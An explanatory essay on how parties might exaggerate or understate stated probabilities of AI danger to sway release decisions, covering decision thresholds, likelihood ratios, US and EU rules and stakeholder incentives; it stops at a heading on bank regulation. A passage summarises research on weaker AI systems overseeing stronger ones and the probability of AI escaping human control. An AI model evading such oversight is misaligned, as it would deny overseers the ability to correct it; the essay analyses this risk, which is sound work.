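# Strategic exaggeration of stated priors in decisions about AI danger

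## How a stated prior sets the bar for calling an AI system dangerous

In decisions about whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a prior is the probability someone assigns to the system being dangerous before considering the evidence at hand. Test results and incident reports then raise or lower that probability, and a decision rule compares the result with a limit. The people a regulator would naturally ask for a prior often stand to gain or lose from the decision. A developer with a product to sell may state a lower probability than it believes, and a campaigner for restriction may state a higher one.

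AI policy already uses limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless mitigated. Most company frameworks do this with capability thresholds, which use what a model can do (help someone build a biological weapon, for instance) as a proxy for risk. Some policy researchers would rather set the limits directly in terms of likelihood and impact. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, caution that for rare or novel catastrophes such estimates involve debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad plausible range. Someone must still supply the prior for a rule written in probabilities, and elementary decision theory shows how much influence this gives them over the decision.

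### The danger threshold

Suppose a regulator can either restrict a system or allow it, and the system is either dangerous or safe. Restricting a safe system is a false alarm, with cost C_FA. Allowing a dangerous one is a miss, with cost C_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of danger after the evidence, allowing the system has an expected cost of p · C_miss and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FA. Restriction is the cheaper action, or at least no dearer, when

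p · C_miss ≥ (1 − p) · C_FA,

which rearranges to

p ≥ t, where t = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If C_FA = 1 and C_miss = 99, missing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the danger threshold t is 1/100, or 1%. The units do not matter, because multiplying both values by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (Elkan 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

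With a threshold of 1%, the regulator restricts even a system that is 98% likely to be safe, because allowing a dangerous system would do far more harm than restricting a safe one. Similarly, in Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

### The evidence bar

The likelihood ratio, L, measures the strength of evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). With π for the prior,

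odds of danger after the evidence = L · π/(1 − π).

The threshold t, turned into odds, is C_FA/C_miss (1 to 99 in the example). The regulator therefore restricts the system when L reaches

L* = ((1 − π)/π) · (C_FA/C_miss).

This is the evidence bar, and its formula is standard. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2013) uses it in logarithmic form for software that decides whether a recording comes from a particular speaker. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives it for any choice between two hypotheses.

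With a prior of 0.01%, the odds against danger are 9,999 to 1, and L* = 9,999/99 = 101. The evidence must be more than 101 times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe before the regulator acts. With a prior of 1%, the bar is 1, because the prior equals the threshold. With a prior of 10%, it is 9/99, or 1/11. A bar below 1 means that the regulator restricts by default, and the evidence must favour safety by more than 11 to 1 for the system to go unrestricted. Moving the stated prior from 10% to 0.01% therefore raises the bar by a factor of 101 × 11, or about 1,100, with no change in the evidence.

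Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and a pass has one of about 1/9.5. If the prior is 0.01%, a flag raises the probability of danger to 0.18%, which is still under the threshold, so the regulator allows the system. If the prior is 10%, even a pass leaves the probability at about 1.2%, so the regulator restricts it. The test can change the decision only for priors between roughly 0.06% and 8.8%. Outside that range, the choice of prior determines the decision, whatever the test result.

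Sewell (2021), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, works through a similar case from product regulation. The law requires that a device survive a drop onto a hard floor at least 90% of the time. A sceptical regulator starts with a prior that gives the product a 20% chance of meeting the requirement. The manufacturer has dropped 100 similar but not identical devices without a breakage, and uses this experience to set a prior that gives the product about a 99.998% chance. Reaching 95% confidence that the product meets the requirement would take 28 drops without a breakage under the regulator's prior, and none under the manufacturer's.

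It is also hard to show that a test meets a high bar. In 2010 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology moved the operating point of its speaker recognition contest by two orders of magnitude. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, the participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and the organisers underestimated how many trials they needed. As a rule of thumb, they recommend trusting an error rate only after seeing at least 30 errors of that kind. For a test's flag to carry a likelihood ratio of more than 101, the test must raise false alarms on fewer than one safe system in 101. Documenting that rate by the rule of 30 would take about 3,000 safe systems, so a prior of 0.01% may require stronger evidence than anyone can show they have.

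The same formulas show that the prior and the costs act only in combination, so dividing the prior odds by ten has the same effect as dividing C_miss by ten. If a legislature sets in law how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but then accepts a prior from an interested party, that party can undo the legislated ratio through the prior it states.

If danger really is rare, the bar ought to be high. A high bar also protects developers of safe systems, because the chance that evidence about a safe system will reach a bar of L* by bad luck is at most 1/L*. This bound follows from the argument in *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios*. But the case for the bar assumes that π is somebody's actual belief.

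### A panel of five

Let the regulator ask five people for a prior on the same system, with costs of 1 and 99 as before.

| Member | Belief | Interest in the decision | Evidence bar at that prior | Cheaper action with no further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | gains if the system is allowed | 10.1 | allow |
| B | 0.5% | gains if the system is allowed | 2.0 | allow |
| C | 0.8% | none | 1.25 | allow |
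| D | 2% | wants the system restricted | 0.49 | restrict |
| E | 5% | wants the system restricted | 0.19 | restrict |

With no further evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so each prior is compared directly with the 1% threshold. If all five state their priors honestly, three fall below the threshold and two above. C, who has no stake either way, has the prior closest to the threshold.

The regulator needs one probability, so it must combine the five by some pooling rule (a formula that turns several reports into one). Pooling creates the temptation to exaggerate. If the regulator consulted only A, A could state 0.1%, see the system allowed and have no reason to say anything else. When the regulator consults all five, A may worry that E's 5% will push the combined probability above the threshold, and may state 0.001% instead. E can reason the same way about A. Whether exaggerating works depends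 on whether the report is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the decision.

A and B, who gain from release, also think the system is safer than D and E do. People who think a technology is safe are more likely to build it or invest in it, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to campaign against it. Interests and sincere beliefs will therefore line up to some extent even when everyone on a panel is honest, so this pattern alone doesn't show dishonesty.

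### Belief, report and shading

A party's belief is the probability it holds, and its report is the probability it states. Shading means reporting a probability other than one's belief in order to influence a decision. The motive is the party's stake, which is what it gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from any payment for accuracy. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) builds a formal model on these distinctions. In its leading example, a city asks climate scientists how likely an extreme storm is, and spends more on flood barriers the higher the probability they report. A scientist whose property would lose value if a barrier went up nearby has reason to understate the risk, while one with ties to a construction company has reason to overstate it.

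In the flood model, spending rises smoothly with the reports, so even slight shading changes spending a little. With a danger threshold of 1%, shading changes the decision only if it moves the combined probability across the threshold. Suppose a developer is the regulator's only adviser, believes the probability is 2%, and would profit from release. Reporting 0.9% is enough to avoid the danger label, and few outsiders would find the difference suspicious.

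If restricting a safe system causes a loss of 1 unit and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 99, understating the probability of danger can do more harm than overstating it. Suppose a developer believes the probability is 10% but reports 0.01%, so the regulator allows the system. By the developer's own belief, the expected loss to society is 0.10 × 99 = 9.9, compared with 0.9 if the system were restricted. If an advocate believes 0.1% but reports 10%, so the regulator restricts the system, the expected loss by the advocate's own belief is about 1.0, compared with about 0.1 if it were allowed. Overstatement can never add more than 1 unit of expected loss, while understatement can add close to 99. This is a reason to worry more about low reports, but it depends entirely on the choice of 1 and 99, which someone who gives more weight to delayed benefits will dispute.

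### Why a prior is easier to shade than a test result

Unlike a test result, a prior about AI danger has no data file to check. The record of a test includes prompts, transcripts and scores, and a second laboratory can run the test again. A developer can still choose a flattering test or hide a bad run, but doing so leaves traces that an auditor may find.

In medicine, by contrast, priors often summarise earlier trials. A statistician can express the strength of such a prior as a number of patients, so others can ask who those patients were. Under its draft guidance of January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration expects a company that borrows outside information for its prior to justify the borrowing, fix it in advance and show how the conclusions respond to other assumptions (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). Sewell's manufacturer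 could likewise show the regulator his 100 unbroken devices, and the regulator could argue about how similar they were. For a new kind of AI system, there is no comparable population of past systems, some of which turned out to be dangerous, to argue about.

Statisticians have long known that analysts can influence a conclusion through their choice of prior. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) rejects the idea that Bayesian methods stop researchers from manipulating their results, because choosing a prior gives them even more discretion. *Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors* (2026) names the extreme case "prior hacking" and defines it as choosing the conclusion first, then solving for the prior that produces it under Bayes' rule, given the evidence. When the only possibilities are dangerous and safe, the required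 prior odds are the desired odds divided by the likelihood ratio. If the imaginary test flags a system with a likelihood ratio of 18, a developer who wants the final probability of danger to be a reassuring 0.9% would announce a prior of 0.05%. Fixing the prior before the test prevents this calculation, but it does little against a developer who can guess the result, and nothing on the panel of five, where there is no test.

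A shaded prior is also protected by how widely honest people disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%, but warns that people mean different things by the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides better evidence, because its participants had time to sort out misunderstandings. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, and 11 people concerned about AI examined one another's arguments. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well. The question was about AI as a whole, not any single system, so the figures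 give only an idea of scale, but using the two final medians as priors in the running example would make the evidence bar differ about 200-fold.

A party can exaggerate its prior without inventing a number, by choosing which published estimate to quote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. If the threshold for calling a system dangerous were 1%, a developer could accurately quote the first figure to fall below it, and an advocate could accurately quote the second to exceed it. A party can also choose whose estimates to quote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard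 event on AI risk gave an average probability of 50.5% for human extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

### Motivated belief

Motivated belief falls between sincere disagreement and shading, because a person's interests have shaped the belief itself. An engineer whose savings are in company shares may come to find the arguments for danger weak, and then sincerely report 0.1%. This is not shading, since the engineer believes the number, but the number is lower than it would have been without the shares. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions motivated cognition as one possible reason why its two groups converged so little. One commenter on the study suspected the concerned side in particular, since people who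 are right about an approaching catastrophe would be among the most important in history, while the forecasters had little to lose by conceding a percentage point or two. Others could raise a similar suspicion about anyone paid by an AI company.

The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A penalty for lying may deter a person who shades, if anyone could prove the lie, but it does not change the motivated believer's number. Neither does a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average when the report equals the belief. A report of 0.1% looks the same from the outside in all these cases. The boundary is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a belief from its elicitation and from the holder's introspective access to it. Someone who feels only that the danger is "around one in a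 hundred" has no exact figure in mind to misreport by writing 0.7% instead of 1.3%, yet with a threshold at 1% that choice may decide the case.

### Credal sets

One response to such vagueness is to replace the single number with a credal set, a set of probabilities all treated as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and suggests picturing the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Theorists usually take the set to be closed and convex, which for a single yes-or-no question makes it an interval that includes its end points. If the regulator admits every belief on the panel and everything in between, the credal set runs from 0.1% to 5%. Evidence updates each probability separately, so a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would move the interval to roughly 1.8% to 49%, wholly above the danger threshold. Without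 evidence, the interval straddles the threshold, and the regulator needs a further principle to choose an action. A worst-case rule, for example, picks the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. The end points of the interval come from A and E, who both have a stake in the answer.

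## Who states probabilities of AI danger, and what each party gains by shading them

The panel of five priors is hypothetical. Under current laws and company policies for the most advanced AI models, regulators mostly read risk assessments that developers write themselves, and a developer can usually complete one without stating a probability.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and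 their results with each new model. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The word "material" implies that some risks are too improbable to count, but the Act sets no probability threshold. One developer could set the threshold at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, and both could comply without stating a probability.

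New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California closely. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes the same duties to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements, which might allow New York to ask for probabilities without passing another law.

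*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. A test result suits this arrangement better than a bare prior, which gives the government very little to verify.

### When a probability counts as a false statement

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. New York's final RAISE Act has the same ban, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 and the New York bill both exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

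Events can rarely prove a probability false. If a developer publishes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and none follows, the number looks fine, and if one does follow, the developer can answer that events with a probability of 0.1% sometimes happen. But the number can still be a false statement of what the developer believes. A company that publishes 0.1% while its own risk team estimates 2% has misdescribed its assessment and would struggle to show good faith. The ban's wording seems broad enough to cover this kind of shading, but proving a violation requires some record of what the company believed.

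An employee may be the most likely source of that record. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Companies also don't have a single belief. The head of a safety team may put the probability at 5% and the chief executive at 0.5%, and a court would have to decide whose opinion the published figure should have matched.

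The exemption protects motivated belief more than it protects shading. An engineer who has sincerely talked himself into believing the risk is 0.1% satisfies the good-faith condition, so the case would depend on whether 0.1% was reasonable. Published expert estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, so a developer could find one to support almost any number.

A company takes more legal risk by stating a number than by using an adjective. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe an investors' suit against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car company. Executives had described the cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". The court held that investors could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", which an engineering standard defines, but not over "fully driverless". It also compared Cruise's public account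 of a collision with the fuller account in the regulatory record, which included that the car had dragged a pedestrian. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells a regulator 2% and tells investors that the risk is negligible gives plaintiffs two statements to compare. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers advising companies, recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements, which is sensible for a company but doesn't help anyone who needs a prior.

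Some AI companies may prefer to say nothing about catastrophic risk. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, commented that the ban gives companies an incentive to stay silent. If they do, a regulator that needs a prior must get one from outsiders, who know less about the system and may have stakes of their own. The ban does not cover these outsiders, so a campaign group or an investor can publish any probability without breaching either Act.

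The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Amendments reduced it from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's bill sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers face them. Investor lawsuits and damage to its reputation could cost a company far more, so it risks more by shading than the statutory maximum.

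### The European Code and company frameworks

The European Union comes closest to asking for a probability. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who may choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet those duties. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify, and include the estimates in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

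AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on current company practice and says the estimates quantify both the probability and the severity of harm. But the Code also accepts estimates in words, and gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example of an adequate one. A regulator with a danger threshold of 1% would struggle to tell whether "unlikely" falls below it, because one provider might use the word for 0.01% and another for 20%.

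Even a numerical estimate under the Code would not be a prior, because the provider makes it after testing the model. In the running example's imaginary test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1/9.5. A developer that reports a 0.5% probability of danger after a pass may have started from a prior of about 4.6%, or it may have started from 0.5% and given the test no weight. The AI Office would need to know which likelihood ratio the developer used to tell the two apart.

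The provider also decides whether its probability estimate is a formal input under the Code. To determine whether a risk is acceptable, signatories normally define tiers by what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates to the definition. They must leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and then justify the result to the AI Office. The AI Act, not the Code, sets legal penalties for misleading the regulator.

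The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may answer with a probability distribution. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission has discussed combining such forecasts across the industry. A developer might state a late date to put off preparing for the next tier, but these forecasts, unlike a probability of catastrophe, can usually be checked within a few years.

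The companies' own frameworks contain even fewer numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

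*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies' frameworks treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on capability rather than probability, such as whether a model can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss, so this threshold depends on a probability, but the company has not published one. Anthropic never set a threshold for its cyber category, which it dropped in February 2026.

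### Expected harm and the Compton constant

Anterola and colleagues propose to make the missing quantities explicit. For each route by which an attacker might use an AI system, they define expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this once with the AI system and once without it, and add up the differences over all the routes. The result is the extra harm the system causes, which they then scale up or down according to how widely the developer releases it.

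A formula with several inputs is easier to shade than a single number, because small changes multiply. A rule might restrict any system expected to cause more than $800 million of extra harm a year. If a developer believes that its system will lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, that 2% of them will succeed and that each success will do $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. Lowering each input by a tenth reduces the total to $729 million, and the system avoids the restriction. A formula can also have many more inputs. Anterola and colleagues break P, the probability that an attack succeeds, into the probabilities of completing each stage. Lowering ten stage probabilities by a tenth each would cut P by nearly two thirds.

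Subtracting existing harm also leaves room for shading. If attackers would cause $6 billion of harm with the system and $5 billion without it, overstating the second figure by 10% halves the difference. Published figures for existing harm vary widely. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. Anterola and colleagues explain why they treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, but an interested party could quote either figure accurately.

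Breaking the probability into stages lets a critic dispute the success rate of one stage and point to experiments, which is impossible with a bare statement of 0.1%. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors as their own priors, chosen for illustration, and want to replace them with structured expert estimates and incident data. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any limit. For AI systems that automate AI research, they stopped using expected harm and based their threshold on the observed rate of progress, which needs no prior probability of danger.

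Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants developers to publish the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, calls this probability the "Compton constant". The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was very small. The paper gives his estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times lower. The story is probably apocryphal, as the paper acknowledges.

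Tegmark's paper models a chain in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, and calculates how often oversight would fail. It presents estimating the Compton constant as a future use of the method, once researchers have tested the method in more realistic settings. The constant would also need a careful definition, because the calculated risk applies to one instance of oversight, and the chance of keeping control falls exponentially as instances accumulate. With a 1% risk in each of 69 independent instances, the chance of losing control at least once is about 50%. A developer could then quote 1% and an advocate 50% from the same calculation.

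According to PC Gamer, Tegmark puts the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. He argues that companies "have to calculate the percentage", and hopes that agreement among several of them would create political pressure for safety measures. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause on developing powerful AI. A company he asked to calculate its Compton constant would know that he hopes to use the answer to press for regulation. If it expected to lose from regulation, it would have a reason to choose assumptions that keep the answer low.

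### How far a report has to move

Suppose a regulator adopts a danger threshold of 1%, and a developer is its only adviser. The developer gains $200 million if the regulator allows its system. It expects each percentage point of understatement to cost it $40 million in legal risk and lost reputation. Reporting a probability just under 1% secures the full $200 million, and reporting a lower one adds nothing.

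If the developer believes the probability is 3%, it has to lower its report by about two points, which costs $80 million, and shading is still profitable. If it believes the probability is 6%, the cost reaches $200 million and shading is no longer profitable. Developers with beliefs between 1% and 6% would therefore all report a figure just below 1%, while the rest would report honestly. A regulator that collected many such reports would find a cluster just below the threshold and almost none between 1% and 6%. Reports from advocates of restriction would cluster at 1%, with a gap below it.

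These amounts are invented, but others would give a similar pattern as long as larger misstatements cost more and everyone knows the threshold. If the regulator kept its threshold secret, developers would have to guess how low to go, and the cluster would spread out. If misstatements cost nothing, a developer would have no reason to stop at 0.9% rather than 0.001%, and the cluster might not form.

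A second adviser changes how far a party must shade its report to affect the decision. Suppose the regulator averages the developer's report with an advocate's and restricts the system if the average is at least 1%. The developer believes the probability is 0.5%, and the advocate believes it is 1.8%. If both report honestly, the average is 1.15% and the regulator restricts the system. The developer can prevent this by reporting any figure below 0.2%. But if the advocate reports 2%, even a report of zero from the developer leaves the average at 1%, and the regulator still restricts the system. An advocate who expects the developer to shade its report down therefore has a reason to add 0.2 percentage points to its own.

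Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes release depend on a probability, so no reported probability is pivotal under either Act. A developer's estimate may still be pivotal inside the company if its own framework ties release to a level of risk. Otherwise, the reasons to shade come from audiences with no formal rule, including investors, voters and legislators considering the next law. Those audiences have no 1% threshold, so a party that wants to influence them may state as high or as low a probability as it thinks they will believe.

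### Developers who overstate and advocates who understate

So far, developers have shaded their stated probabilities of danger down, and advocates have shaded theirs up. This follows from their stakes in a single decision about one system, but most parties have other stakes too.

| Party | Reason to state a low probability | Reason to state a high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the system under review | gets permission to release it | makes the technology look powerful |
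| Rival developer | avoids a precedent that will apply to its own systems | delays a competitor |
| Seller of safety testing or compliance services | keeps developers as clients | gains customers from new rules |
| Campaigner for restriction | sounds credible to sceptics | gets the system restricted; attracts attention |

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues that many of the incentives favor overstating the danger. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. He adds that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also says that frightening claims attract attention and let a company present itself as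 the safe alternative to its competitors, and that new rules create business for firms that help others comply.

Ng also describes how a person might come to hold an exaggerated belief without lying. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention or praise, and makes a stronger one. They then find it hard to back down because they want to stay consistent with what they said before. This is closer to motivated belief than to shading.

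His point about burdening rivals depends on how a law distributes its costs. If a rule costs every developer the same amount, a large company may gain because small competitors can't afford to comply. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to a California State Assembly analysis, TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. That is some evidence that technology companies as a group expected to lose from this law. A licensing system with high fixed costs might divide large companies from small ones.

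It is also easy to explain a stated probability by the speaker's incentives. Safety researchers may owe their jobs to the belief that the risk is high, and developers may owe their profits to the belief that it is low. Anyone can cite these incentives to dismiss either group without learning anything about the risk. Ng writes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits. He also declares his support for open-source AI, which gives him a reason to resist rules that would burden it.

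Developers can often satisfy both kinds of incentive at once by stating a high probability that AI in general will cause a catastrophe and a low one that their own next model will. The high figure makes the technology sound important, and the low one gets the model released. Both can also be honest beliefs, since a person may think that today's systems are safe and that those of 2032 will not be. A regulator applying a rule about a single system therefore has to ask for a prior about that system. The regulator cannot infer from a figure for AI as a whole what the developer believes about the model or which way it would shade that estimate.

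Advocates of restricting an AI system can understate their probability of danger to seem more credible and so make restriction more likely. Suppose everyone takes a stated probability seriously when it is close to zero, nobody does at 50%, and the share falls steadily in between. An advocate who believes 60% and wants the largest average effect on listeners would then state 25%, which maximizes the stated probability multiplied by the share of listeners who accept it. The same advocate could go much lower before a regulator who restricts systems above a 1% probability of danger, because 5% would lead to the same decision as 60% and sound far more moderate. It is hard to say how common such understatement is, because nobody who does it has a reason to admit it.

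### The dispute of September 2026

A public argument about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how poorly outsiders can judge whether someone gains by overstating or understating the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

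Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous communications mistake or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at up to $2 trillion. People who agreed on the facts, including the date of the sale, disagreed about whether a high stated probability of danger would help or hurt the company. If it would help, Hubinger may have exaggerated, but if it would hurt, he stated it against his employer's interest.

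Others had already given similar estimates. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly". The share sale can't explain why other people reached similar numbers earlier. It might explain the timing or emphasis of a statement, though Amodei also had a company to promote in 2025. Hubinger may also have meant what he wrote.

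Hubinger's figure would be of little use in a rule about one system, because it covers every AI system anyone may build in the next ten years. A regulator deciding on a particular model would need to know how much of the risk that model adds. The precision of such figures is also doubtful. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton describes people who estimate these probabilities, including himself, as "just giving you their gut feeling".

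### Rivals who discount warnings

Suspicion that a laboratory's warnings are marketing does damage even when it is wrong. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses two competing laboratories. Each has a private system that warns it of danger and must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory benefits if its warning persuades its rival to slow down, so the rival has reason to suspect that the warning exaggerates the risk.

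In the model, the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in the evidence the laboratories share. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

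The imaginary test from the running example, which flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, illustrates the size of the effect. A rival with a prior of 0.1% and a danger threshold of 1% has an evidence bar of about 10, so it would act on an honestly reported flag, which has a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender would announce a flag whatever the test showed. An announcement then has a probability of 91% if the system is dangerous and 14.5% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio drops to 6.3, below the bar, and the rival ignores the warning. If the rival puts the chance of a strategic announcement at 50%, the ratio drops to 1.8.

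The suspicion that others might exaggerate harms even an honest laboratory, which may respond by exaggerating too or by not bothering to warn. The same problem arises when a regulator hears from developers and campaigners. Honest parties on both sides therefore have a reason to want outside verification, such as an independent evaluator with access to the test.

### Gaps between groups

If shading were common, laboratory staff and outsiders with opposite stakes might state noticeably different probabilities. Existing surveys provide little direct evidence on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise grouped participants by opinion, not employer, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend.

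Estimates from well-known individuals don't follow a clear pattern by employer either. According to Axios, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has put the probability of catastrophe at around 20%, and Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability at 99.99%. These few people may mean different things by catastrophe, and their estimates can't replace a survey of staff. But the estimates are evidence against the idea that people who run AI companies always state low numbers.

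A careful survey might still find a large gap between laboratory staff and other engineers, and self-selection could produce all of it. Suppose laboratories offer jobs to 1,000 qualified engineers, half of whom believe the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% and half 20%. In the first group, 40% accept. In the second, only 10% do, because the rest don't want to contribute to something they consider dangerous. The laboratories then employ 200 engineers who believe 1% and 50 who believe 20%. The average belief is 4.8% among staff and 12.4% among everyone else, and the medians are 1% and 20%, even though all 1,000 engineers answered honestly and no one's job affected what they believe.

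Resignations would widen the gap. If half of the 50 worried engineers left, the average inside the laboratories would fall to 3.1% without anyone changing their mind. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because people who consider AI very dangerous may join a laboratory's safety team to reduce the danger. That team could then honestly report higher probabilities than the public does. A regulator that consulted only the safety team would get a different impression of the company from one that consulted only the sales department.

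A regulator can't tell from the size or direction of a gap between groups whether anyone is shading their probabilities, because self-selection could also explain the gap. The regulator would learn more from a case in which a party's stake changed while its evidence stayed the same, since self-selection can't explain why the same party would then state a different number.

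## Testing whether reported probabilities have been shaded: evidence from bank regulation

Such a case arose in Germany in 2007, when new capital rules for banks took effect. Some of the default probabilities a bank reported began to determine how much capital it had to hold, while others did not affect its capital requirement for up to five years. A bank could report both kinds at once, and two banks could report different kinds for the same borrower.

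### How a stated probability sets a bank's capital

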